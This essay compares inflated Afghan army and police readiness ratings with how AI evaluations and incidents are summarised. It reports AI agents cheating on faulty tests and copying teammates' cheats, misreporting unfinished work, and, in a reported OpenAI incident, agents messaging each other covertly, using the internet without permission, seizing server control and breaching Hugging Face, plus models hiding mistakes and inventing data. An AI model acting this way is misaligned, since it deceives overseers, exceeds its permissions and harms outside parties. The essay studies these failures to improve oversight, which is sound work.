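AI agents can now run tests and write up the results, so the first reporter in the chain may itself be a model. How well an agent works and how accurately it reports are separate questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If that is the share of tasks completed, and the agent reported half of its failures as finished, then out of 1,000 tasks it would complete 726 but report 863 as done. About 16% of the tasks it reported as done would be unfinished, an error rate that the OSWorld score does not measure.

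Agents can also learn from one another to pass off bad work as good. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and set out the plans in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

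Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or not. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Judged by the number of accepted submissions, the team would have looked very successful.

Agents often copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been caught. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record that was almost always labeled "rejected". Agents often wrote that the earlier acceptance had shown the approach was allowed. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to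 pass a test that correct code fails, which may be why some copied it anyway.

A single sentence in the instructions could also start the cheating. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Results also varied by problem. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every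 task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread very quickly, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

An AI grader may also be biased towards its own work. Removing a rater's stake in the result would not remove this bias, because the AI has no tour to defend or product to launch. One way to look for the bias is to compare the model's grades with those of people who apply an independent standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of people, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models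 in a later round, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard for an employee.

A model that passed its own work on these tasks would be grading too generously by Epoch's standard. Epoch may also have been biased, since it was comparing the models with its own staff.

### Countermeasures

The Afghan army had raters who were not responsible for the units' progress. A validation team from ISAF Joint Command examined army units before they could receive a CM1, the top rating, but nobody did this for the police. Over the year to January 2010, top-rated police districts lost their rating almost twice as often as top-rated army units. Validation may have kept weak army units out of the top grade, but the difference is far from proof of this, because the police also had severe shortages of advisers. By February 2010 the command had moved four of its seven army validation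 teams to training work. SIGAR recommended extending validation to the police, which would have required more teams.

Checking only the top grades also cannot catch a unit that stays below the top grade to keep its advisers. An independent rater should also check some units just below the top grade. An AI company can do the same with models that score just below a capability threshold, using outside evaluators or an internal team that does not report to the people releasing the model.

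Changing the consequences of a rating can reduce the bias at its source. The validation team warned against shrinking adviser teams as soon as a unit reached CM1, because such units still had problems to fix. SIGAR recommended that the command consider rewarding units for independently confirmed top-level abilities. The reward would have had to be worth more to a unit than keeping its advisers.

A company or army that cannot rate everything twice can give a random sample a second rating, by someone who has not seen the first. The nearest Afghan equivalent was a plan to compare the Afghan forces' own readiness reports with the coalition's ratings three times, starting in August 2013. SIGAR reported that the command received the Afghan data for August in October and expected to finish the analysis by the end of December. Four months is a long wait during a war, and would be longer than many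 AI release schedules allow.

Even a small sample can reveal widespread inflation. If a quarter of all units are overrated and a second rater can recognise them, the chance that a random sample of 15 contains none is

0.75¹⁵ ≈ 0.013,

or about 1%. If only 5% are overrated, the chance is 46%, so a clean sample does not rule out a few bad ratings. For AI evaluations, the second grader should not know which model produced the work or whether it is due for release. A model should not grade its own output even with the name removed, since it may recognise its own style.

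Reviewers should also examine increases, decreases and unchanged ratings at the same rate. ISAF Joint Command moved in this direction after it replaced the CUAT. An order in September 2013 specified what advisers' comments had to explain, and the military told SIGAR that it now checked every narrative. SIGAR accepted that the order met its concern and dropped a recommendation for clearer guidance. However, the military described the check as ensuring that each narrative contained adequate information, and a well-written but mistaken narrative could pass it. When there are too many ratings to check, reviewers can take a random sample from each group, so that raters can't count on avoiding review by leaving a rating unchanged.

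When AI agents write the reports, people need to read some of the raw logs, including logs of tasks that the agent reported as successful. They can then count the failures it presented as successes, which they can't learn from its summary. An AI reviewer can help them cover more logs, and the one in Vaid's experiment was very good at spotting cheats. The people in charge should also remove any cheat they find from the shared record, because other agents may copy it even after a reviewer has rejected it.

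Warnings work better if they come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, only 2 did. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did after the same warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

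## Summarising results without hiding the gaps

Someone has to reduce hundreds of ratings to a few figures before they reach a general or a chief executive. Those figures can mislead even if each one is accurate and every rater was honest, often because the summary leaves out what nobody measured.

### Units that nobody assessed

SIGAR's 2014 audit lists the number of police and army units at each CUAT level for each of six quarterly cycles, along with the number that advisers did not assess. The table compares the first cycle, from January to April 2012, with the last, from April to July 2013. The totals and percentages are calculated from SIGAR's counts.

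| | Police, early 2012 | Police, mid-2013 | Army, early 2012 | Army, mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top level | 65 | 64 | 20 | 93 |
| Assessed at a lower level | 277 | 52 | 180 | 102 |
| Not assessed | 24 | 401 | 4 | 121 |
| All units | 366 | 517 | 204 | 316 |
| Top level as a share of assessed units | 19% | 55% | 10% | 48% |
| Top level as a share of all units | 18% | 12% | 10% | 29% |

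In July 2013 a briefing could have said that the share of assessed police units at the top level had risen from 19% to 55%. That was true, but there was one fewer top-rated unit than at the start. The share rose because advisers were assessing far fewer of the other units:

64 ÷ 116 assessed units ≈ 55%, but 64 ÷ 517 units in all ≈ 12%.

The choice of starting point affected the apparent trend too. Over the six cycles, the number of top-rated police units was 65, 49, 71, 43, 57 and 64. A briefing that started in late 2012, when the number was 43, could have shown a rise of almost half in six months.

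The army's figures hold up better. Advisers assessed 195 army units at the end, compared with 200 at the start, so a shrinking denominator cannot explain the rise from 10% to 48%. But the list of army units had grown by 112, and the number of unassessed ones by 117. To see how much the unassessed units could matter, assume first that none of the 121 was at the top level, and then that all of them were:

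93 ÷ 316 ≈ 29%, and (93 + 121) ÷ 316 ≈ 68%.

If the existing ratings were right, the true share was between the two. The same calculation for early 2012 gives 10% to 12%. Even the lowest figure for 2013 is more than twice the highest for 2012, so missing ratings can't explain the army's improvement. For the police, the range was 18–24% in 2012 and 12–90% in 2013, which is too wide to tell whether they got better or worse.

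It is hard to say which end of these ranges was closer to the truth. ISAF Joint Command wanted to move advisers from units that no longer needed them to weaker or newer ones, so some of the unassessed units may have been among the best. But advisers stayed away from places that were too dangerous, where the police were probably struggling. Officials at the command told SIGAR that they became less confident in their overall assessment as they advised fewer units.

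Even the summary at the front of SIGAR's audit leaves out most of this. It cites the army's rise from 20 to 93 as an example of improvement and adds that the number of unassessed units also increased. It doesn't give the figures of 121 and 401, or mention that the police had no more top-rated units than before. SIGAR was investigating unreliable assessments and had no reason to flatter the Afghan army, so it probably wanted to keep the summary short.

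### Old ratings without a date

Under the earlier CM system, headquarters reused old police ratings when new reports did not arrive. In December 2009, the worst month in SIGAR's 2010 audit, headquarters was missing 32 of 72 reports. Over six months, it was missing 130 of 566, or 23%. Officials blamed a shortage of advisers, handovers between teams, technical problems in sending reports, and the reluctance of some NATO police teams to mentor because of the danger or their governments' restrictions.

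Some of the reused ratings were four months old, which was long enough to matter. Only 9 of the 31 top-rated police districts got through the year to January 2010 without losing a grade. If districts fell at a steady rate over the year, the chance that a CM1 was still correct after four months was

(9 ÷ 31)^(4/12) ≈ 0.66,

so about a third of CM1 ratings that old would have been too high. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores the four districts that regained the grade, and some districts had ratings for only part of the year. But the direction of the error is clear. An old CM3 can be wrong either way, while an old CM1 can only be too high, since there is no better grade to move up to.

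By March 2010, Baghlan-e Jadid, the police district that kept its CM1 rating after its advisers left, had not been assessed for about nine months. By the same formula, it had a 40% chance of still deserving the rating, and its real chances were worse. Officials told SIGAR that the district was "overrun with insurgents." A US military official in the region said that most of its police had no uniforms and most had not received basic training. There was good reason to doubt the rating even without a visit, because two other districts had almost graduated from the same programme and then slipped back after their original advisers left.

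Only 15 police units held the top grade in the March summary, so one bad entry was a noticeable part of the total. Officials at ISAF Joint Command and the training command agreed that it was misleading to mix unmonitored districts with those that advisers were actively rating.

In some reports to Congress, the Defense Department filled gaps in the opposite way, by giving CM4, the lowest grade, to police units that had received equipment or training but had not been assessed. It reported ratings for as many as 559 units, although by March 2010 advisers were directly assessing only 229. This made the police look worse at first, but it could also make later reports show progress that hadn't happened. If advisers reached 100 of the unassessed units and found that 40 deserved a CM3, the next report would show 40 units moving up a grade, although none of them had changed.

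### What a summary of an AI test can leave out

A summary of an AI evaluation can leave out more than a unit rating can, because the result depends heavily on how the testers set up the evaluation. The summary can omit the model version, the tests they did not run, the runs that failed, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, involved nearly all of these. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier simulations, but it did not do so in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older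 GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally limit their help with hacking, and it warned that the results did not reflect performance with safeguards on.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other conditions. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for an attack. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. They had no internet access. AISI said people should read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling," because the models could probably do more than the test required.

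GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and Constantin (2026) used its time in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The article also gives the median, 15.4 hours and $168, and mentions directly below the headline that safeguards were off. Someone who saw only the headline would think the attack usually took a third of the time it did. Thesis9 also criticises coverage that compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the network, since building a test is a different job from passing it.

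| Condition | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Anyone with the public version can do this |
| No security team responding | The model can evade people who are looking for it |
| Extra access at the start | The model broke in from outside |
| Median of 15.4 hours | The fastest run was typical |
| "A floor, not a ceiling" | The test measured the most the model can do |

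A two-sentence summary could read: "With its cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a small simulated company network in all 12 runs. It started with more access than intended and faced no human defenders, but it may be capable of more." The last clause matters because an executive who wanted to release the model could otherwise quote only the conditions that make the result less worrying.

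AISI's own summaries vary in what they include. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that safeguards were off but omits the setup error and the missing security team. It also gives no results, so it has little room to exaggerate them. The blog post's phrase "every completed run" leaves out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's score only slightly, from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12, or 92%. If faults had ended half the runs, the same phrase would have hidden a large gap in the results.

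The same post says that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI network, The Last Ones. When AISI first reported that result, it said the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The post leaves out the seven failures, probably unintentionally, which makes Mythos Preview look more reliable than it was and the advance between April and December look smaller.

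AISI had not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy, so a reader can't conclude that only OpenAI's models can beat it. Treating the untested models as failures would repeat the Defense Department's mistake of giving a CM4 rating to police units nobody had assessed. AISI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more computing power or different instructions.

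### A score of zero

How hard the testers tried is the test condition most easily left out of a summary, because a low score looks the same whether they tried hard or not. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned of how well its coding agent resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. A security researcher then designed a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

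The firm's number may have been right. If the 720 runs were independent, they would imply a success rate below about 0.5% for that kind of attack. But running the same scenarios more often could not show how the agent would handle an attack outside the set. A better summary would have been "none of these 72 scenarios worked," which limits the claim to the scenarios tested.

Reports on dangerous abilities have a related problem when they mix different kinds of success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) in another set "at least once". The second figure depends on how many tries the model had at each challenge, because even a model that usually fails will probably succeed once if it has enough tries. If a summary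 gives both percentages without the number of tries, readers may compare them as if they measured the same thing.

### System cards and launch announcements

A system card can support different summaries. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 rates the new models "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The card also describes a more permissive version that refuses fewer cyber requests, which OpenAI offers only to approved security users and continues to monitor. Hearing "the model is rated Critical" would alarm a board member, while hearing "the public version has tighter safeguards" would reassure them. Both statements are fair, and anyone deciding on release needs to hear both and to know who gets which version.

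The label "Critical" also doesn't show which of two criteria a model has met. OpenAI applies it to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or to one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI's result is evidence that the model meets the second criterion, but a reader who knows only the label might assume it had met the first too.

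Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement praised the model for "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently." Independent tests found cases in which Astra went beyond its assigned task. OpenAI was comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra could behave better than Sol and still overstep. To weigh the praise, a reader would need to know how many tasks the testers gave each model and in how many it crossed a boundary.

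The same model's hacking results differ even more widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but it solved none of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests. A summary that reported only one of these results could make the model look either unbeatable or reassuringly limited. The ExploitBench score is already at the maximum, so it cannot show how much further the model could go. The Elite challenges can still measure improvement, but a reader who saw only that result would not have been prepared for AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network.

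### Countermeasures

The easiest remedy is to put the denominator next to every share. "64 of 517 police units at the top level, 401 not assessed" fits on one line of a briefing. In 2010 SIGAR recommended that ISAF Joint Command count the missing reports every month, count the questions that advisers had marked "not observed," and add a "not assessed" level. The CUAT later included that level, which made the arithmetic on the police and army tables possible. The change only partly worked, because a writer further up the chain could still quote "20 to 93" and leave out the rest of the row.

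A summary should also give the date when each result was observed, and change the entry to "not assessed" once the result reaches a set age. With a three-month limit, Baghlan-e Jadid would have dropped out of the top grade by autumn 2009. By January 2013, ISAF Joint Command was instead filling gaps with ratings up to 18 months old. An entry for an AI model also needs the exact version and settings, because a test of a pre-release model can be out of date within a week if the company changes the model or its safeguards.

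When there are gaps, the summary can give the best and worst cases, as in the army's range of 29% to 68%. For a dangerous ability, the worst case should guide the decision until the tests are finished. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra. After preliminary tests, it said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security to match. The cautious reading was correct, because OpenAI later rated the model Critical, the first to receive that rating. If OpenAI had reported only confirmed results, it would have had to say at that stage that the model had not reached the threshold.

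Some ranges, like the 12% to 90% for the police, are too wide to help anyone decide. Checking some of the missing cases can narrow them. ISAF was considering spot assessments of particular units in 2013, but had not confirmed the idea when SIGAR finished its review. If advisers had visited 40 of the 121 unassessed army units, chosen at random, and found 10 at the top level, the estimated share of all army units at that level would have been about 35% to 43%, allowing for chance, instead of 29% to 68%. The choice would have to be random, because advisers who visited only the safest units would probably have overestimated the share at the top level.

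Following the same units over time also prevents a change in coverage from looking like progress. The system that replaced the CUAT rated the same units each month, and officials said this made trends easier to see. But it rated brigades, which typically contained six battalions each, so one grade could cover both a strong battalion and a weak one. An AI company can avoid this trade-off more easily by running the same tests on every new model, reporting each result separately, and listing any added tests separately.

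Attaching the original reports lets a sceptical reader check the summary against them. SIGAR's auditors reviewed 87 police checklists from October 2009 and 113 from January 2010, and noticed that the number of "not observed" answers varied widely. The summaries sent up the chain did not mention unanswered questions. ISAF Joint Command had the same police files but not enough staff to analyse them, so access helps only if somebody has time to read at least a sample. The people who took the measurements could also read the summary before it goes up the chain. They already know which conditions mattered and would need only a few minutes to notice that one was missing.

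## Getting warnings to senior leaders

Routine summaries leave things out, so an organisation also needs escalation, a way to pass a warning quickly to someone with the authority to act on it. During the Afghan war, many warnings reached senior leaders, who overruled them or kept them private. At OpenAI in 2026, staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, but let the tests continue.

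### What Afghan war leaders knew

The Washington Post published the Afghanistan Papers in December 2019, after a three-year court fight to obtain more than 400 SIGAR interviews with people involved in the war. In August 2021, days after the Afghan government fell, the National Security Archive (2021), which obtains and publishes government records, released declassified memos and cables.

The interviews are frank, but many of the people interviewed were speaking in hindsight. Richard Boucher, who handled South Asia at the State Department from 2006 to 2009, said in 2015 that the government had not known what it was doing, but he may not have thought so in 2006. The memos and cables are better evidence of what leaders knew at the time.

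In March 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote to his top aides that the situation in Afghanistan was "drifting" and suggested a weekly meeting about it. Later that day he said in a long television interview that the Taliban were gone, and he never mentioned the drift. In September 2003 he complained that intelligence reports made it sound as if the government knew a great deal about the enemy but contained nothing he could act on.

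Some bad news reached Rumsfeld outside the normal chain. In August 2002 Roger Pardo-Maurer, a Special Forces reservist in Kandahar, wrote a 14-page email warning that the fighting was far from over. Senior Pentagon officials passed it around, partly because it was funny and partly because Pardo-Maurer had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense. A sergeant who held the same opinion but had no contacts in Washington would probably have had fewer readers.

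Other warnings lost force on their way to senior leaders. In early 2005, a regular security update included two pages of "horror stories" about the Afghan police. Rumsfeld sent the pages to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, whose department was responsible for training the police, and told her that their wording was as "graceful and non-inflammatory" as possible. In 2006, the retired general Barry McCaffrey visited Afghanistan at the military's request. He called the police "disastrous" and reported that Afghan leaders were terrified that the Americans would leave within a few years. Rumsfeld's covering note to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs highlighted the Afghan army's shortage of small arms and the proposal to nearly double its size, so someone who read only the note would have learned about the two problems that money could most easily fix.

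Two ambassadors sent blunter warnings. In 2006 Ronald Neumann cabled that "we are not winning in Afghanistan; although we are far from losing," and asked for more resources. In November 2009 Karl Eikenberry, by then the ambassador, wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton opposing more troops and warning that "we overestimate the ability of Afghan security forces to take over." The next month General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, told the Senate, "we are going to win." President Obama sent 30,000 more troops and set an 18-month deadline for starting to bring them home.

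Eikenberry's warning reached a senior leader before the decision, so the reporting chain had worked, although he lost the argument. In a second cable, he asked mainly for more time and a wider review. The National Security Archive suggests that he may have learned his opposition was unwelcome, but Clinton's side of the correspondence is still classified.

### Did deception keep the war going?

Max Boot makes the main objection to blaming optimistic reports in *Did the Government Mislead the Public About the War in Afghanistan?*, written during Donald Trump's first term. Boot supported the war and had informally advised its commanders. He accepts that official accounts were too rosy but thinks the deception was mostly inadvertent. He argues that counterinsurgencies produce conflicting evidence and that can-do commanders notice the successes. Commanders also wanted to protect their troops'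 morale and their own careers. In Iraq, Boot heard one commander after another say that the previous unit had made a mess and that things were now improving, and he met the same tendency in Afghanistan.

Boot then argues that the spin did not work. In a 2013 poll, only 26% of Americans thought the military was giving an accurate picture of the war. Policymakers could read bleaker assessments from the intelligence agencies, and presidents Bush, Obama and Trump all doubted what the military could achieve. They kept troops there because they feared withdrawal would bring down the Afghan government and return the Taliban to power, so they quietly lowered their goals from winning to not losing.

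McChrystal has also defended the people involved. He saw them completing their assigned tasks and thought they were neither stupid nor dishonest.

John Sopko, the head of SIGAR, was much harsher when he told Congress in January 2020 that there was "an odor of mendacity" about the whole subject and that official claims of progress often did not hold up under scrutiny. He said the system's incentives almost required people to lie. He counted omission as lying, and complained that the government had classified nearly all the bad news of the past few years.

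Boot and Sopko agree on more than their language suggests. Boot's remark that nobody won promotion by admitting failure describes the incentive Sopko complained about. McChrystal's defence also fits Sopko's evidence, because an officer can complete every assigned task and still contribute to a false overall picture. They differ over intent, and the documents support each of them in places. Rumsfeld knew of a problem on the day he left it out of an interview, so he was not simply passing on a mistake. McChrystal may well have believed what he told the Senate.

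On why presidents stayed, Boot has the better case. Neumann and Eikenberry had sent clear warnings, and the collapse Boot expected after a full withdrawal did happen. But he overestimates how much scepticism can do for a leader. Suppose that half of all districts are improving, and that commanders report progress in 95% of those and in 80% of the rest. A president would hear of progress in 87.5% of districts. If he knew how inflated the reports were, he could work out that the true figure was about half. For any one district, however, a report of progress would tell him very little:

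0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

A report of progress would raise the chance that the district is improving from 50% to 54%. A senior leader would know that many of the reports were wrong, but not which ones. The rare report of no progress would be far more useful, because it would have an 80% chance of being right.

Boot also concedes that no president candidly told the public that the policy was not to lose. The poll shows that most Americans distrusted the military's account, but not that they knew what their government was trying to do.

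### What better reporting could have changed

Better reports would probably not have ended the war in 2009, when the president sent more troops despite having heard serious doubts about the Afghan forces. They would probably not have prevented the 2021 withdrawal either, since Donald Trump and Joe Biden both wanted to leave.

Honest ratings could have changed how leaders planned. McChrystal's strategy depended on holding off the insurgents for a year or so while the Afghan forces matured, and Obama's deadline left little time for that. If the ratings had shown that most battalions could not keep themselves supplied, a president who still wanted to stay could have set a longer timetable or built a simpler army. One who wanted to leave could have prepared for a fast collapse. McCaffrey reported in 2006 that Afghan leaders thought they needed fifteen years of support. A president might accept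 three more years of war to avoid a Taliban victory, but not fifteen. The decision therefore depended on estimates of how soon the Afghan forces could fight alone, as well as on the fear of withdrawal that Boot describes.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of what its staff knew before the breach. During training in May, AI agents meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. In late May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents using the internet without permission.

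On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and found that the agents were using a server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed. Responders then found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and started a new one. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

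| Date in 2026 | What staff had found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The significance was still not clear to response leaders in July |
| 27 June | The message board, linked to a hacking test | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the server | Responders took the server offline and rebuilt it |
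| 7 July | Known weaknesses fixed | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests that day |

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June. The warning therefore did not reach the leaders from the team that had noticed the messages in May, or even from within the part of the company that handled security alerts. It is unclear whether nobody told the leaders or somebody did and they did not understand the warning's significance.

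OpenAI's plausible explanation is that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who finds a compromised server wants to remove the intruder and close the hole, and here that led to rebuilding the server. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would have been more likely to ask why agents with separate tasks were cooperating, and that question was a reason to keep the tests off. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, so the most visible sign of the problem disappeared before the tests restarted.

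The purpose of the test probably also made the warnings look less serious. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to find out how well its models could hack, so staff could easily take signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the monitoring in place failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

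OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, is more critical. It says the signals "should have" done so and admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also took the harsher view, reading the technical report as showing that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

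Later evidence made the May signs look more serious. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI had described some use of exposed accounts in its August report, but said it had no evidence linking this to the July breach.

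The two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about poor monitoring, like Eikenberry, reached people with the authority to act, who decided to go ahead. Faster escalation would not have helped with their warning, though it would have helped with the one of 27 June.

### Two accounts of how OpenAI found the breach

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence directly followed a description of models running code on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had itself noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

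Three days later, Reuters gave a less flattering account, which CTech published as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. OpenAI staff then found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. By the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, the company had already gone to the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them.

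The technical report reconciles much of this. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about its internal systems, and at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and told Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the hack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

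OpenAI therefore detected the intrusion into its own network, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn that its agents had attacked someone else. The July statement described the two discoveries as one. Accounts still differ on when the companies first spoke. Hugging Face's co-founder and three other people told Reuters it was around 20 July, perhaps because they did not count a customer's enquiry.

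That enquiry shows the effect of the lost warnings. On 17 July OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had known for three weeks that agents in a hacking test were moving around the company's network. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check the tests that day, but OpenAI only began stopping the tests two days later.

### What OpenAI changed

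OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behavior requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

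The times in the technical report show how much the 30-minute rule could matter. On 19 July the alarm came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tool. With half an hour each for the notification and the decision, the pause would have come at about 13:03. This assumes responders could tell which tests to stop. OpenAI was also still building the tools to halt all tests of one type at once.

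OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But a tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. Changing the default response to an alarm may therefore matter more than detecting trouble earlier. The responders confirmed on 27 June that the alarm was real. If it had counted as severe, the new rule would have required a pause, and anyone who wanted to continue the test would have had to argue for it.

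*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model added instructions to its own notes that said to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model that could not find earnings data searched for other people's leaked access keys and then invented the data. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking, tried to conceal mistakes during training, and passed messages between training runs that were meant to be separate.

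Any OpenAI employee may now flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other companies, take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed can go to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

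The announcement came after OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The new deadlines address that kind of silence, but they could also help inside the company, because staff have to investigate a case before publishing it. If the team that saw the messages in late May had flagged them on 26 May, and the 12-day deadline had been counted from that day, it would have fallen on 11 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

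If the time limit starts only when reviewers have chosen a track, a case can wait in the queue without missing a deadline. The breach would have gone on the slow track because it involved another company. OpenAI may also delay details for legal or security reasons. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover some of the cases that outsiders would most want to hear about.

### A bad result that stopped a release

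Less than two weeks after that announcement, bad test results did stop a release at OpenAI. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that it cancelled the launch after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

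Accepting this result meant shelving a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks and at writing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision.

This warning may have succeeded where the one in June failed partly because the researchers had test results they could compare with an earlier model's, while the June responders had an odd pattern that nobody had planned for. The finding also arrived when the company had to make a decision anyway, since a launch needs approval, whereas a running test continues until somebody interrupts it. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff can use it internally. A similar requirement before release would make a bad result hard to ignore.

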